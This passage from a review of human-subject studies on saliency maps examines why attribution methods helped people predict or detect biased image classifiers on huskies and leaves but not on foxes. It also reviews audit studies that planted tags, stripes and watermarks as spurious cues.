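None of the attribution methods significantly improved people's predictions. The analysis of variance gave F(7, 233) = 1.26. If the maps made no difference, a value at least this large would occur in about one in four experiments. The plain-gradient group scored almost the same as the baseline, and the other five groups with real maps scored lower. Grad-CAM, which had been the most helpful method on huskies, had the lowest average of any group. Earlier work had found attribution methods unhelpful on ImageNet,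 which was one reason the study included ImageNet.

With about 30 people in each group, a comparison between two groups can reliably detect only large differences. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 0.7 standard deviations in an ordinary two-group test, or about one standard deviation in Tukey's stricter test. The published averages and F value imply that fox scores had a standard deviation of roughly 11 percentage points, so the true benefit would have to be about 8 points for the ordinary test or 11 for Tukey's. The experiment would probably have detected a benefit of about 10 points, the largest found on leaves, but it could easily have missed one of 5 points, or about one extra correct answer per person.

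The null result is more convincing for the methods as a whole than for any one of them. The six groups with real maps contained about 180 people, who averaged 56.7%, compared with 59.9% for the baseline. Allowing for sampling error at the 95% level, the average benefit of the maps was probably no more than about one percentage point. A single method could still have had a modest effect. By the same calculation, the benefit of the plain gradient could have been as high as about 6 points.

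More participants would not have made up for too little training. Fifteen images may be enough to learn that snow means "wolf", but understanding why a network confuses two similar foxes might take hundreds. Two groups improved steadily over the three rounds. The SmoothGrad group rose from 50.3% to 61.4%, and the Gradient × Input group from 50.0% to 62.6%. Both ended slightly ahead of the baseline group, which started and finished at 58.8%. These gains could be the start of real learning, but the control group fell from 60.7% to 48.5% over the same rounds, so swings of this size can occur without help from a map.

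The fox task may also have had no rule for participants to learn. In the husky task, the researchers had trained the model to follow one simple rule, so they knew that a participant could discover it. Nobody knows whether the fox errors follow such a rule. The model might confuse some foxes because of their coats and others because of the lighting or the angle, and some errors might come from pixel differences too small for a person to see. In that case, even a perfectly faithful map would not help people predict the model's next mistake.

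The spread of scores in the fox task suggests that few participants, if any, found a reliable rule. Over 21 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is roughly what the fox results imply. In the husky task, the standard deviation was about 14 points, compared with 10 from luck alone, as one would expect if some people had found the rule and others had not. The fox scores fit a task with no learnable rule and a task whose rule is too difficult to find in 15 images equally well. If another kind of explanation raised people's scores on the same foxes, it would show that there was something to learn.

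Colin and colleagues blame the maps themselves, which show which parts of an image a model relies on but not what it detects there. In their project summary, they argue that attribution methods alone cannot overcome this problem. The fox scores alone can't establish that the maps are at fault, because inadequate training or an unpredictable model would have produced the same result.

The fox task concerned a model's failures in general, and it too was not designed to test bias detection. Colin and colleagues describe bias as a special case of failure. A biased model fails systematically, when the spurious cue points to the wrong class, so a participant has a chance of predicting its errors. The researchers did not plant a cue in the fox photographs or identify one afterwards, so the result is little evidence of whether people would notice that a fox classifier relied on, say, desert sand.

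The 2022 paper concludes that attribution methods gave people meaningful help in two of the three tasks, but Fel writes in his 2024 thesis, which includes the same experiments, that the methods were "of little use in understanding the models". The paper's summary fits the bias-detection results better, because a saliency map helped most in the only task with a known spurious cue.

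## Why the maps fail when classes look alike

Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons why saliency maps helped people with huskies and leaves but not with foxes. The fox maps might have been unfaithful to the network, they might have been too complicated to read, or they might have marked parts of the animal that look much the same in both species. For each possibility, the researchers scored every attribution method on every task and compared the results with the utility scores. Only the similarity score set the foxes apart from the other two tasks.

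### Faithfulness and the Deletion score

A map that marks pixels the network doesn't use can teach people the wrong rule, so unfaithful maps were an obvious suspect. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with the Deletion score, the measure researchers use most often to compare attribution methods. A computer removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map marks as most important, and records the class score as it goes. If $x_{-q}$ is the image without the top fraction $q$ of its pixels, then

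$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 S_c(x_{-q})\, dq$$

In a made-up example, the score stays at 0.9 until 10% of the pixels are removed, then drops to 0.1. Deletion is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the score drops only after 60% are removed, Deletion is 0.58, because the map ranked many unimportant pixels too high. A lower Deletion means a more faithful map, so the researchers report 1 − Deletion to make higher values better.

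The fox maps were about as faithful as the others. Across methods, the relation between faithfulness and utility was weak and possibly negative. Some of the least useful methods on huskies and leaves had some of the best faithfulness scores. Colin and colleagues also tried two other measures, Insertion and µFidelity, which predicted utility no better. Insertion adds the most important pixels first and tracks how fast the class score rises. µFidelity hides random sets of pixels and checks whether their total importance matches the fall in the score.

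Colin and colleagues warn that concentrating on faithfulness may come at the expense of usefulness, but six methods are too few to show that. The methods also differ in sharpness, noise and coarseness, so a faithful but noisy map may have been less useful than a coarser one because it was harder to read. The Deletion score is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Something has to replace the removed pixels, and the choice of replacement favors attribution methods that use the same one internally. Like LIME and occlusion, the score also depends on how a network reacts to unnatural-looking images. The results are a good reason not to choose a method for human users by its Deletion score, but they leave open whether faithfulness itself matters.

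### Complexity and compressed file size

An accurate explanation can still be too complex to understand. For example, a full list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could learn anything from it. The researchers measured each map's complexity by its size as a compressed JPEG file, which is larger for scattered dots than for a smooth blob. The ideal measure would have been Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the map, but no general procedure can compute it.

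On huskies, simpler maps were clearly more useful, and the simplest were the most useful. The leaf results were inconclusive. The fox maps were no more complex than the others, so complexity can't explain why they failed. Participants' total time on the task showed no link with usefulness, though hard-to-read maps might be expected to slow people down.

Even the husky result may have little to do with complexity itself. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps work best when their coarseness matches that of the cue. If a plain gradient map breaks a field of snow into specks, a viewer can't tell whether the model uses the snow as a whole or some combination of small details. File size can't distinguish this explanation from one based on complexity, because coarse maps also compress well.

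### Similarity between the marked regions

To test the remaining explanation, Colin and colleagues used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which passes two pictures through a trained network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. This measure approximates human judgments of similarity well. They cut out the patches each method marked as most important and compared those from one class with those from the other. They report 1 − LPIPS, so a higher number means the patches look more alike. Methods in bold significantly improved people's predictions.

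| Attribution method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.304 | **0.334** | 0.378 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | **0.411** | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | **0.285** | **0.286** | 0.384 |
| Grad-CAM | **0.241** | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | **0.282** | 0.277 | 0.410 |

Every fox score is higher than every husky score. Colin and colleagues propose that attribution methods may stop being useful beyond a certain level of similarity, however faithful or simple the maps are. The leaf results don't fit a fixed cut-off, though, because Integrated Gradients maps still helped there with a score of 0.411, slightly above the highest fox score.

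The correlation between similarity and utility, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.75 across all 18 combinations of method and task. Roughly three quarters of the shared variation comes from differences between the averages of the three tasks, so the correlation depends largely on three data points. The tasks also used different networks and required different amounts of prior knowledge, and only the husky and fox tasks balanced the model's right and wrong predictions. Any of these differences could have contributed to the low fox scores.

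Comparing methods within a task avoids this problem but leaves only six data points per task. The correlation is −0.97 for huskies, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes. Without Gradient × Input, the leaf correlation falls to zero. The fox correlation means little because no method helped in the fox task.

The husky correlation holds when any outlier is removed, but it has a simpler interpretation. That model relied on the background, so a correct map would highlight snow in the pictures labeled "wolf" and mostly grass in those labeled "husky", which looks very different. A map that wrongly highlighted the animals would show similar fur in both. Low similarity scores may therefore just be a sign that a map correctly highlighted the background.

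### Where the evidence is and what it is

Colin and colleagues explain the fox result by noting that saliency maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. When the evidence is a snowy background, the location is almost enough to identify it, because a bright patch over snow contains little except snow. A bright patch over a fox's ear is harder to interpret, because the same patch could appear whether the model uses the ear's shape, the width of its base, its size or its color.

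Viewers can sometimes work out what the maps leave out. If the maps mark the ears in every picture, a viewer can compare the ears of animals labeled "kit fox" with those labeled "red fox" and look for a difference. This works when the difference is easy to see once they know where to look, as it may have been with the leaves. But they may be unable to find the difference if the ears look alike, or if the ears differ in several ways and 15 examples are too few to tell which difference matters.

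People benefited from the maps in the leaf task, even though those maps gave no more information about content than the fox maps did. Missing content therefore seems to matter most when people can't recover it by comparing the marked regions. This could plausibly explain the fox results, but the experiment can't confirm it, partly because the network's fox errors may not follow any learnable rule. A stronger test would keep the task the same and change one property of the map at a time.

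### Changing only the correctness of the map

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, did this for faithfulness, which they call correctness. They showed participants line graphs instead of photographs, because people can often classify a photograph from what they already know. Each line wandered at random and contained one planted bump, which pointed up in Class A and down in Class B. The random movement produced other bumps of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the planted one. Instead of a trained model, the experiment used a simulated AI that always followed this up-or-down rule, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct map looked like.

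For one group, the heatmap sat on the planted bump. For the other groups, the researchers slid it sideways until 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the bump, without changing its general appearance. The 200 participants each made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. Unlike Colin and colleagues, the researchers left the maps visible during the test. This didn't give away the answer, because the heatmap showed where the bump was but not which way it pointed.

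| Overlap with the bump | Participants | Mean accuracy | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would average 50%. The groups with 70% and 55% overlap did significantly worse than the group with perfect maps (p < 0.001 for both), and the drop from 85% to 70% was also significant (p = 0.006). Baer and colleagues ruled out a further loss of ten points, or two answers in 20, between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2.

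So faithfulness does matter, at least when people have no other information. This is compatible with the weak correlations Colin and colleagues found. As Baer and colleagues point out, existing attribution methods often differ only slightly in faithfulness scores but a great deal in appearance, and appearance could easily determine which maps people learn from.

A displaced map may have hurt people's judgments by changing the shape they saw under the highlight. A map shifted left covers mainly the rising side of an upward bump, and a map shifted right covers mainly the falling side. A downward bump has the same two slopes in the opposite order. Since the direction of the shift was random, anyone who judged by the slope under the highlight would have been guessing. But the experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the poor maps misled people or merely failed to help.

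The group with perfect maps provides the best evidence on the where-versus-what argument. These maps gave the right location, the two kinds of bump pointed in opposite directions, and the rule was very simple. Scores still fell into two clusters, with only 23 of the 51 participants getting at least 16 of the 20 answers right and many of the others staying near chance. People can evidently struggle with the task even when the map gives the correct location and the classes don't look alike.

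Of the 23 participants who predicted the AI's decisions accurately, 12 described its rule correctly, nine described a wrong pattern and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have known the rule but lacked the words for it, which is plausible because the graphs were abstract. They may also have learned to respond to certain shapes without forming an idea of how the AI decided. Someone who can predict a biased model's decisions but misunderstands its rule might tell its developers to fix the wrong thing.

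Across the four groups, 23 other participants described only the colored regions and did not mention the line underneath. Participants' sense that they understood the AI was also a poor guide to whether they did. In the group with 55% overlap, where accuracy was close to guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect maps.

### What viewers already know

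Baer and colleagues removed prior knowledge on purpose. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue formally that explanations can do only part of their work without it. They distinguish three things a person might want to understand about an input $x$: its true label $f(x)$, the model's prediction $g(x)$, and whether the model is wrong,

$$z(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq g(x) \\ 0 & \text{if } f(x) = g(x) \end{cases}$$

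An attribution method uses only the model and the input, not the true label. Chen and colleagues derive two theorems from this. An explanation can help people work out the model's prediction when they can't see it. When they can see it, the explanation by itself gives them no more information about the true label or about whether the model is wrong.

They illustrate this with an alien who sorts articles by topic and knows no human language. The alien can learn from a highlight on "basketball" that the model connects this string of characters with the sports category, but the highlight doesn't help it judge whether the connection makes sense.

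The theorem about errors depends on the strong assumption that the predicted label contains all the information the model can provide about the right answer. Real classifiers also produce confidence scores, which come from the model alone and can indicate possible mistakes. The assumption is more reasonable for saliency maps, which mark locations and don't measure certainty.

Unlike the alien, people have intuitions about the task, and Chen and colleagues describe two kinds. Intuitions about relevance concern whether a model should use a feature at all. Most people would object, for example, to a model that uses race to predict whether someone will reoffend. Intuitions about mechanism concern how a feature should affect the answer. People might expect, for instance, that more education goes with a lower risk of reoffending. A saliency map shows which parts of the picture count, so viewers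 can judge whether those parts are relevant. It gives them little help in judging mechanism, because a highlighted ear doesn't show which ear shape counts toward which fox.

Readers can also misjudge which words are relevant. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that detects fake hotel reviews partly by the word "Chicago". The word may be a real sign of invention, at least in that collection of reviews, because the fake reviews were all about Chicago hotels and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or the neighborhood. A reader who rejected the model because a city's name looks like a spurious cue could therefore be raising a false alarm.

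To see how intuitions affect people's responses, Chen and colleagues asked 242 online participants to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a simulated model's prediction, and a highlight on one of the two features. Half of the predictions went against the common expectation that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "A" and "B". These participants, who had little to check the model against, agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

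Seventy of the participants who saw the real names held the common expectation about income. When the model's prediction matched that expectation, they agreed with the prediction 91% of the time if the highlight was on education and 84% if it was on age (p = 0.017). The predictions were the same in both cases, so the highlight probably made the difference. The profiles were invented and had no true incomes, so the experiment shows how intuition affects agreement, but not whether it improves accuracy. Someone inspecting a biased model may therefore find its predictions more convincing when the highlight is on a sensible feature.

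### How people reason from highlighted features

Good intuitions help only if people use the explanation. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people use explanations with tables of five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content and pH. Twenty students thought aloud while predicting a classifier's output. The researchers turned these strategies into cognitive models, or computer simulations of a person's reasoning, and found the model that best fitted each of 335 online participants.

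Some participants saw how important each attribute was but not which class it favored. Of these, between 37% and 39% used earlier examples to work out which class each attribute favored and then added up the evidence, which was the most accurate strategy. Another 18% to 37%, depending on the dataset, focused on the most important attributes and recalled cases with similar values. Between 3% and 7% looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the values themselves. The other 22% to 35% answered as if they had no explanation. One student had explained this choice by saying that relying on the importance scores often led to wrong answers anyway.

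When the explanation also showed which class each attribute favored, the responses of all participants, except those whose answers looked random, best fitted the strategy of adding up the evidence. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that saliency maps may be harder to interpret when they leave out negative evidence, as Grad-CAM does. Leaving it out can't be a decisive handicap when the cue is obvious, since Grad-CAM was the most helpful method on huskies.

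Tables are easier than images because each attribute already has a name and a value. With an image, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues note, people must turn the highlighted region into a concept before they can reason about it. The percentages may not carry over to images, but similar habits seem to exist. In the study by Baer and colleagues, participants who described only the heatmap did much the same as those who read the importance scores without the values.

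### Why snow is easy to recognize as wrong

To catch a biased model with a saliency map, a viewer has to identify what the marked region contains, see how it differs between the classes, and decide whether the model should be using it. When a model uses snow to tell wolves from huskies, the snow is so easy to recognize that only the last step takes any thought. Viewers can reject the rule because they know that a wolf on grass is still a wolf, even if they don't know how the anatomy of wolves and huskies differs.

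A cue on a fox's ear would be much harder to reject. If most of the kit foxes in a training set had the sun behind them, the network might learn to recognize them by a spurious cue, the glow of light through their ears. A faithful map would mark the ears, but so would the map of an unbiased network that compared ear size. Ears are a reasonable feature for identifying a fox, so a viewer would have no reason to suspect the biased network.

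Even the alien could learn that the classifier answers "wolf" when there is snow, but recognizing that this is a bad rule takes some knowledge of the task. Most of the online workers could not have made that judgment in the leaf task, because they didn't know which features distinguish the two plant families. They might have recognized a problem if the classifier had relied on a stain on the specimens' mounting paper, but if it had relied on damage to the leaf edges, they could have learned to predict its answers without noticing anything wrong.

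## Unknown and invisible cues: would people reject a biased model?

Someone auditing a model before release must decide whether to reject it, often with no hint of what might be wrong. Two studies led by Julius Adebayo, a computer scientist at MIT, put people in that position.

The earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. Playing the role of a quality-assurance tester at a company that sells animal classifiers, participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and saliency maps. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

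Participants judged a sound model and four kinds of defect. For three of the defects, the researchers trained one model on random labels, reset the last layer of another to random values, and ran the sound model on breeds it had never learned. All three produce wrong predictions, and participants rejected the models mainly because they could see that the breed names were wrong. The researchers note that this may be specific to dogs, which many people can identify without help.

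The fourth defect was a spurious cue. In the training photographs, each breed had its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and a canyon for beagles. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so participants could learn little about the defect from the predictions. Here most participants did cite the maps, saying that the maps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected.

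With SmoothGrad, the average rating was 3.77 for the sound model and 1.98 for the biased one. With the plain gradient it was 3.88 and 2.35. With Integrated Gradients, however, people rated the biased model slightly higher, at 3.05 against 2.81. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants were uncertain about the biased model, because the ratings varied widely and some people still recommended it. That conclusion is fair, but the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that people failed to identify defective models using the maps, even though the difference in ratings was large for two of the three attribution methods. The study had no baseline condition, though, so some participants may have objected simply because every Great Pyrenees stood in snow.

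### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested cues that an auditor might not think of or might not see, unlike a background that fills half the picture. They used three image collections: hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they added a small text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a slight blur of the background to images from only one class. In the bone-age task, for example, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the X-rays of children in the pre-puberty stage.

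Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, so the researchers measured reliance with a spurious score. They took images without the cue that the model did not assign to the cue's class $j$, added the cue $c$, and counted how many predictions changed to $j$:

$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\hat{y}(x \oplus c) = j \,\big|\, \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's prediction for image $x$, and $x \oplus c$ is the same image with the cue $c$ added. If the model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to stages other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model spurious (what this report calls biased) if it scored above 0.85 for any cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

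This check is better than the one in the caption experiment because it shows what a model does when the cue contradicts the picture. But it also limits the study to models that follow the cue almost every time. A model with a score of 0.5 would count as neither biased nor normal, though it could do a lot of harm in a hospital.

### Comparing the maps of biased and normal models

Before testing people, the researchers compared saliency maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They defined measures for three situations that an auditor of the bone-age model might face.

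In one scenario, the auditor suspects the tag and inspects a tagged X-ray. The Known Spurious Signal Detection measure (K-SSD) scores how closely the biased model's map matches an ideal map that marks only the tag, so a high score is good.

In another case, the auditor doesn't know about the tag and inspects an X-ray without one. The Cause-for-Concern Measure (CCM) compares the biased model's map with a normal model's map of the same X-ray. A high score means the maps are similar, which is bad because the biased model looks normal.

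Finally, the X-ray may carry a tag that the model ignores. The False Alarm Measure (FAM) compares the normal model's map with the biased model's map of that X-ray. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the tag. A high score on either measure is bad, because the map would lead an auditor to conclude that a normal model is biased.

The table gives the bone-age results for the tag.

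| Measure | Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | Biased model, tagged X-ray; ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CCM | Biased and normal models, untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| FAM | Biased and normal models, tagged X-ray | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| FAM-GT | Normal model, tagged X-ray; ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

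Guided Backprop is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. It has the best K-SSD score and the worst score on everything else. A likely reason is that its maps depend so little on what the network has learned that they look similar for a biased model and a normal one. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers, and the Guided Backprop maps hardly changed.

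The other methods also have fairly high K-SSD scores, but comparing these with FAM-GT shows that most of each score has nothing to do with the model's reliance on the cue. On bone age, SmoothGrad's map has a similarity of 0.66 to the ideal map of the tag when the model relies on the tag (K-SSD) and 0.53 when it doesn't (FAM-GT). On dog breeds the figures are 0.76 and 0.73, and for the plain gradient the normal model's map is the closer match (0.76 against 0.71). Part of this similarity may come from empty space, since an ideal map is blank except for the tag and any mostly dark map will match it there.

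### Does a low Cause-for-Concern score mean an alert?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from CCM that the maps don't reveal a cue that nobody suspects. The scores support this for Guided Backprop. But for the other three methods, the scores are between 0.32 and 0.42 across all three tasks, and nearly all of them count as weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. The biased model's maps of ordinary images therefore look quite different from the normal model's, which should make an alert more likely, given how the measure is defined.

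The difference could be a real sign of bias, since a model that has learned to rely on a tag may use the bones less, and its maps may highlight places that a radiologist would find odd. But it could equally be noise, because gradient maps are speckled and two normal networks might also produce maps that match only weakly. The researchers trained five copies of each model from different random starting points, so they could have measured how much normal models differ from one another. They report no such comparison, and without it we can't tell whether a CCM of 0.37 reflects bias or noise.

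Even a real difference would be of limited use in practice, because CCM compares two models and an auditor usually has only one. Without a normal model for comparison, the auditor would have to recognize that the map is strange. So a high CCM is good evidence that a method will fail, but a low CCM isn't evidence that it will work.

The paper also argues that, because FAM is generally higher than CCM, the maps are more likely to raise a false alarm than to expose a faulty model. This doesn't follow, because a low CCM is the favorable result. If the two numbers can be compared at all, they support the opposite conclusion.

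The paper's results for the background blur appear to conflict. On bone age, K-SSD falls to between 0.13 and 0.21, which means the maps hardly mark the blurred region even when the model depends on it and the auditor knows where to look. But the appendix contains a second set of bone-age scores, labeled SISM-GT, in which SmoothGrad scores 0.84 for the blur instead of 0.20. The paper never defines SISM-GT, though it appears to stand for the same comparison, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its finding on invisible cues is therefore less secure than the abstract suggests.

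### Two hundred people decide whether to deploy

For the human study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and randomly assigned them to one of two groups. They explicitly told the informed group about possible spurious cues and told the blinded group nothing. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5, this time for whether they would recommend the model for deployment.

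Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. The first alternative was TCAV, the concept-based explanation from the caption experiment. To use it, someone collects images that contain a concept, such as the tag, and fits a simple classifier that uses the network's internal responses to separate them from other images. TCAV then measures whether a shift toward the concept raises the score for a class. The computed tests showed how much the result depends on which concept is tested. In the bone-age task, the scores for six parts of the hand that radiologists examine did not distinguish the biased model from the normal one. Only testing directly for the tag or the stripes revealed those biases, and testing directly for the blur did not reveal that one.

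The second alternative ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction, estimated from how much the model's error on the inspected image would change if a training image were given more weight in training. This method can make a biased model look especially sound. Given a tagged pre-puberty X-ray, it ranks other tagged pre-puberty X-rays at the top, so a larger share of the influential images belong to the correct class. The researchers warn that this may give an auditor false confidence.

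The table shows the median ratings, with an asterisk where the paper reports a statistically significant result.

| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, informed | Biased model, blinded | Biased model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With no explanation, the median rating for the biased model was 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad it was 3 in both. It fell to 2 only among informed participants who used TCAV.

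Adebayo and colleagues interpret this as a failure. A median of 3, the middle of the scale, means that at least half of the participants gave the biased model 3 or more. If a hospital had asked these participants whether to install the model, most would not have said no. Blinded participants did not clearly reject the biased model, whichever explanation they saw. Adebayo and colleagues found it more surprising that informed participants clearly rejected it only with TCAV.

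The same numbers also support a more favorable reading, which Müller's review leans toward. SmoothGrad moved the median for the biased model in the right direction without making people suspicious of the normal model, whose median stayed at 4. The shift was statistically significant for blinded participants. Moving people from "probably yes" to "not sure" is useful if their doubt leads them to investigate further.

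TCAV's advantage also shrinks once the normal model is included in the comparison. Informed TCAV users gave the biased model a median rating of 2 and the normal model a 3, while informed SmoothGrad users gave them 3 and 4. On these medians, TCAV users rated both models lower but were no better at telling them apart. The warning about hidden cues probably contributed to the lower ratings. Among people with no explanation, the normal model's median was 4 in the blinded group and 3 in the informed group, while the biased model's was 4 in both. Warning people about hidden cues without giving them a way to find one seems to have lowered the rating of the normal model, not the biased one.

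Medians of whole-number ratings are imprecise for such comparisons, since a drop from 4 to 3 could mean that a few people changed their minds or that nearly everyone did. Participants gave reasons for their ratings, but the paper doesn't report how many named the planted cue, so it's unclear whether blinded SmoothGrad users had spotted the problem or just disliked how the maps looked. The paper also combines results across cues, giving one figure for each combination of explanation, model and group. The claim that people can't detect an invisible cue such as the blur therefore rests on the computed scores, not on anything participants did.

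The blinded group is the more important of the two, because saliency maps would be most valuable to someone who doesn't yet know what to test. An auditor who already suspects a tag doesn't need a map. They can easily paste the tag onto a hundred images and count the predictions that change, as the researchers did for the spurious score.

### A cue that is missing from the picture

Adebayo and colleagues point out that a blinded auditor can learn about a cue from a saliency map only if the inspected image contains the cue and the map explains the class that the cue favors. If the tag on an X-ray favors another class, a map for "late puberty" may show nothing unusual.

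In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep but left the test images unaltered. The network learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep without one as cows. When they applied Grad-CAM to one of these mistakes, the map mainly highlighted the sheep. An auditor would probably have concluded that the network was using the right part of the image and had simply confused the two animals.

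Their alternative draws the map on the training images instead. For a training image and a test image, it computes how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on each, and measures how well the two changes agree:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{train}}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error and $\theta$ its weights. A high $S$ means learning from the training image also helps with the test image. The derivative of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels shows which part of that image matters. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps marked the square.

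The ranking alone is weak evidence here, because the training images of sheep carried the square and any influential sheep would have shown it. The maps are more informative. Bacha and George tested them on small pictures of dogs, ships and cars by adding a colored square to between 0% and 100% of the dogs used in training. As the square became more common, the network increasingly mistook ships with a square for dogs, and a growing share of the most important pixels fell inside the square. Neither experiment included human participants, so it is still unclear whether an auditor would notice the square and understand what it meant. The method also requires access to the training images, which a hospital that buys a finished model may not have.

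### Maps that mark whatever stands out

When the cue is in the picture, an auditor may instead suspect a normal model. A bright tag on a map suggests that the model relies on the tag, but the FAM-GT scores show that a normal model's map can highlight it too. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this highlighting depends on what the model has learned.

They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first, a translucent white watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, making it a spurious cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each and carried no information. The third had no watermarks. The network trained on the first version depended on the watermark. Its AUROC (the chance that it gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat) was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern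 of watermarks and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The network trained on the second version scored about 0.89 on both.

The researchers then made maps of the same test images with and without the watermark, and computed the relative importance of the watermarked area:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance per pixel inside the watermark}}{\text{average importance per pixel in the whole image}}$$

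A value of 1 means the area is no more important than the rest of the picture. The following averages are for Integrated Gradients on pictures of cats.

| Watermark in training | Test image with watermark | Test image without watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Equally on cats and dogs | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Never | 2.44 | 1.17 |

The watermark stands out in every map of an image that contains it, and it stands out most for the network that never saw one in training. Across the five attribution methods in the study, whether the test image contained the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in RIW. Whether the watermark had been a spurious cue or unrelated to the class in training explained only 2–3%. The biased network's maps gave it slightly more importance on average, but the difference is far too small to notice by looking at a few maps. A simple edge-detection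 filter, which does not use the network at all, marked the watermark about as strongly as Integrated Gradients did for the first two networks.

The watermark was always in the same place, so for the biased network an empty area there was evidence of a cat, and just as informative as the watermark itself. Yet the last column shows that none of the methods gave that empty area more than 1.17 times the average importance.

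Brightness explains part of the result. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the color code reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The photographs contained the same information and the networks did equally well, but Integrated Gradients gave the watermark less importance than before. Its importance even fell below that of the same area without a watermark for the two networks trained with watermarks. This is probably because the method multiplies by each pixel's distance from a baseline. With an all-zero baseline, a bright watermark gets a large multiplier under the original code and a small one under the reversed code.

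The finding may not apply equally to every attribution method. The study left out SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and occlusion, and it used one type of network with default settings. Maps that marked the watermark also weren't always wrong. The network trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that contained one, so the watermark did affect its answers. A map can correctly show that a feature influenced a prediction and still mislead an auditor who takes it as proof that the model learned to rely on that feature.

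Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes in which the cue was also the most eye-catching part of the image. The husky results of Colin and colleagues hold up fairly well against that objection, because their control map didn't help. Neither of the deployment studies had a control map, so some participants who rated a biased model lower may have been reacting to a conspicuous patch that an unbiased model's map would also have highlighted.

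## Spotting single mistakes: everyday photographs, dog breeds and altered images

An auditor judges a model as a whole, but most users have a single image and a single prediction to judge. Spotting a mistake in that prediction is different from detecting a bias, which is a pattern across many predictions. A biased model may well classify a given image correctly, while an unbiased one may misclassify it, for instance because the animal is partly behind a fence.

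Both jobs require the viewer to work out what the marked region contains and whether it is a good reason for the label. Experiments on single mistakes can show how hard this step is, because researchers can ask the same question about household objects, which everyone knows, and about dog breeds, which few people know well.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, made this comparison with 320 laypeople. Of these, 161 judged everyday ImageNet photographs and 159 judged dog breeds. In each of 30 test questions, participants saw an image, the label a ResNet-34 network had given it and the network's confidence score, and decided whether the label was correct. They first read a short definition of the label and saw three training images of that class, so they didn't need to know already what a lorikeet, for example,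 looks like.

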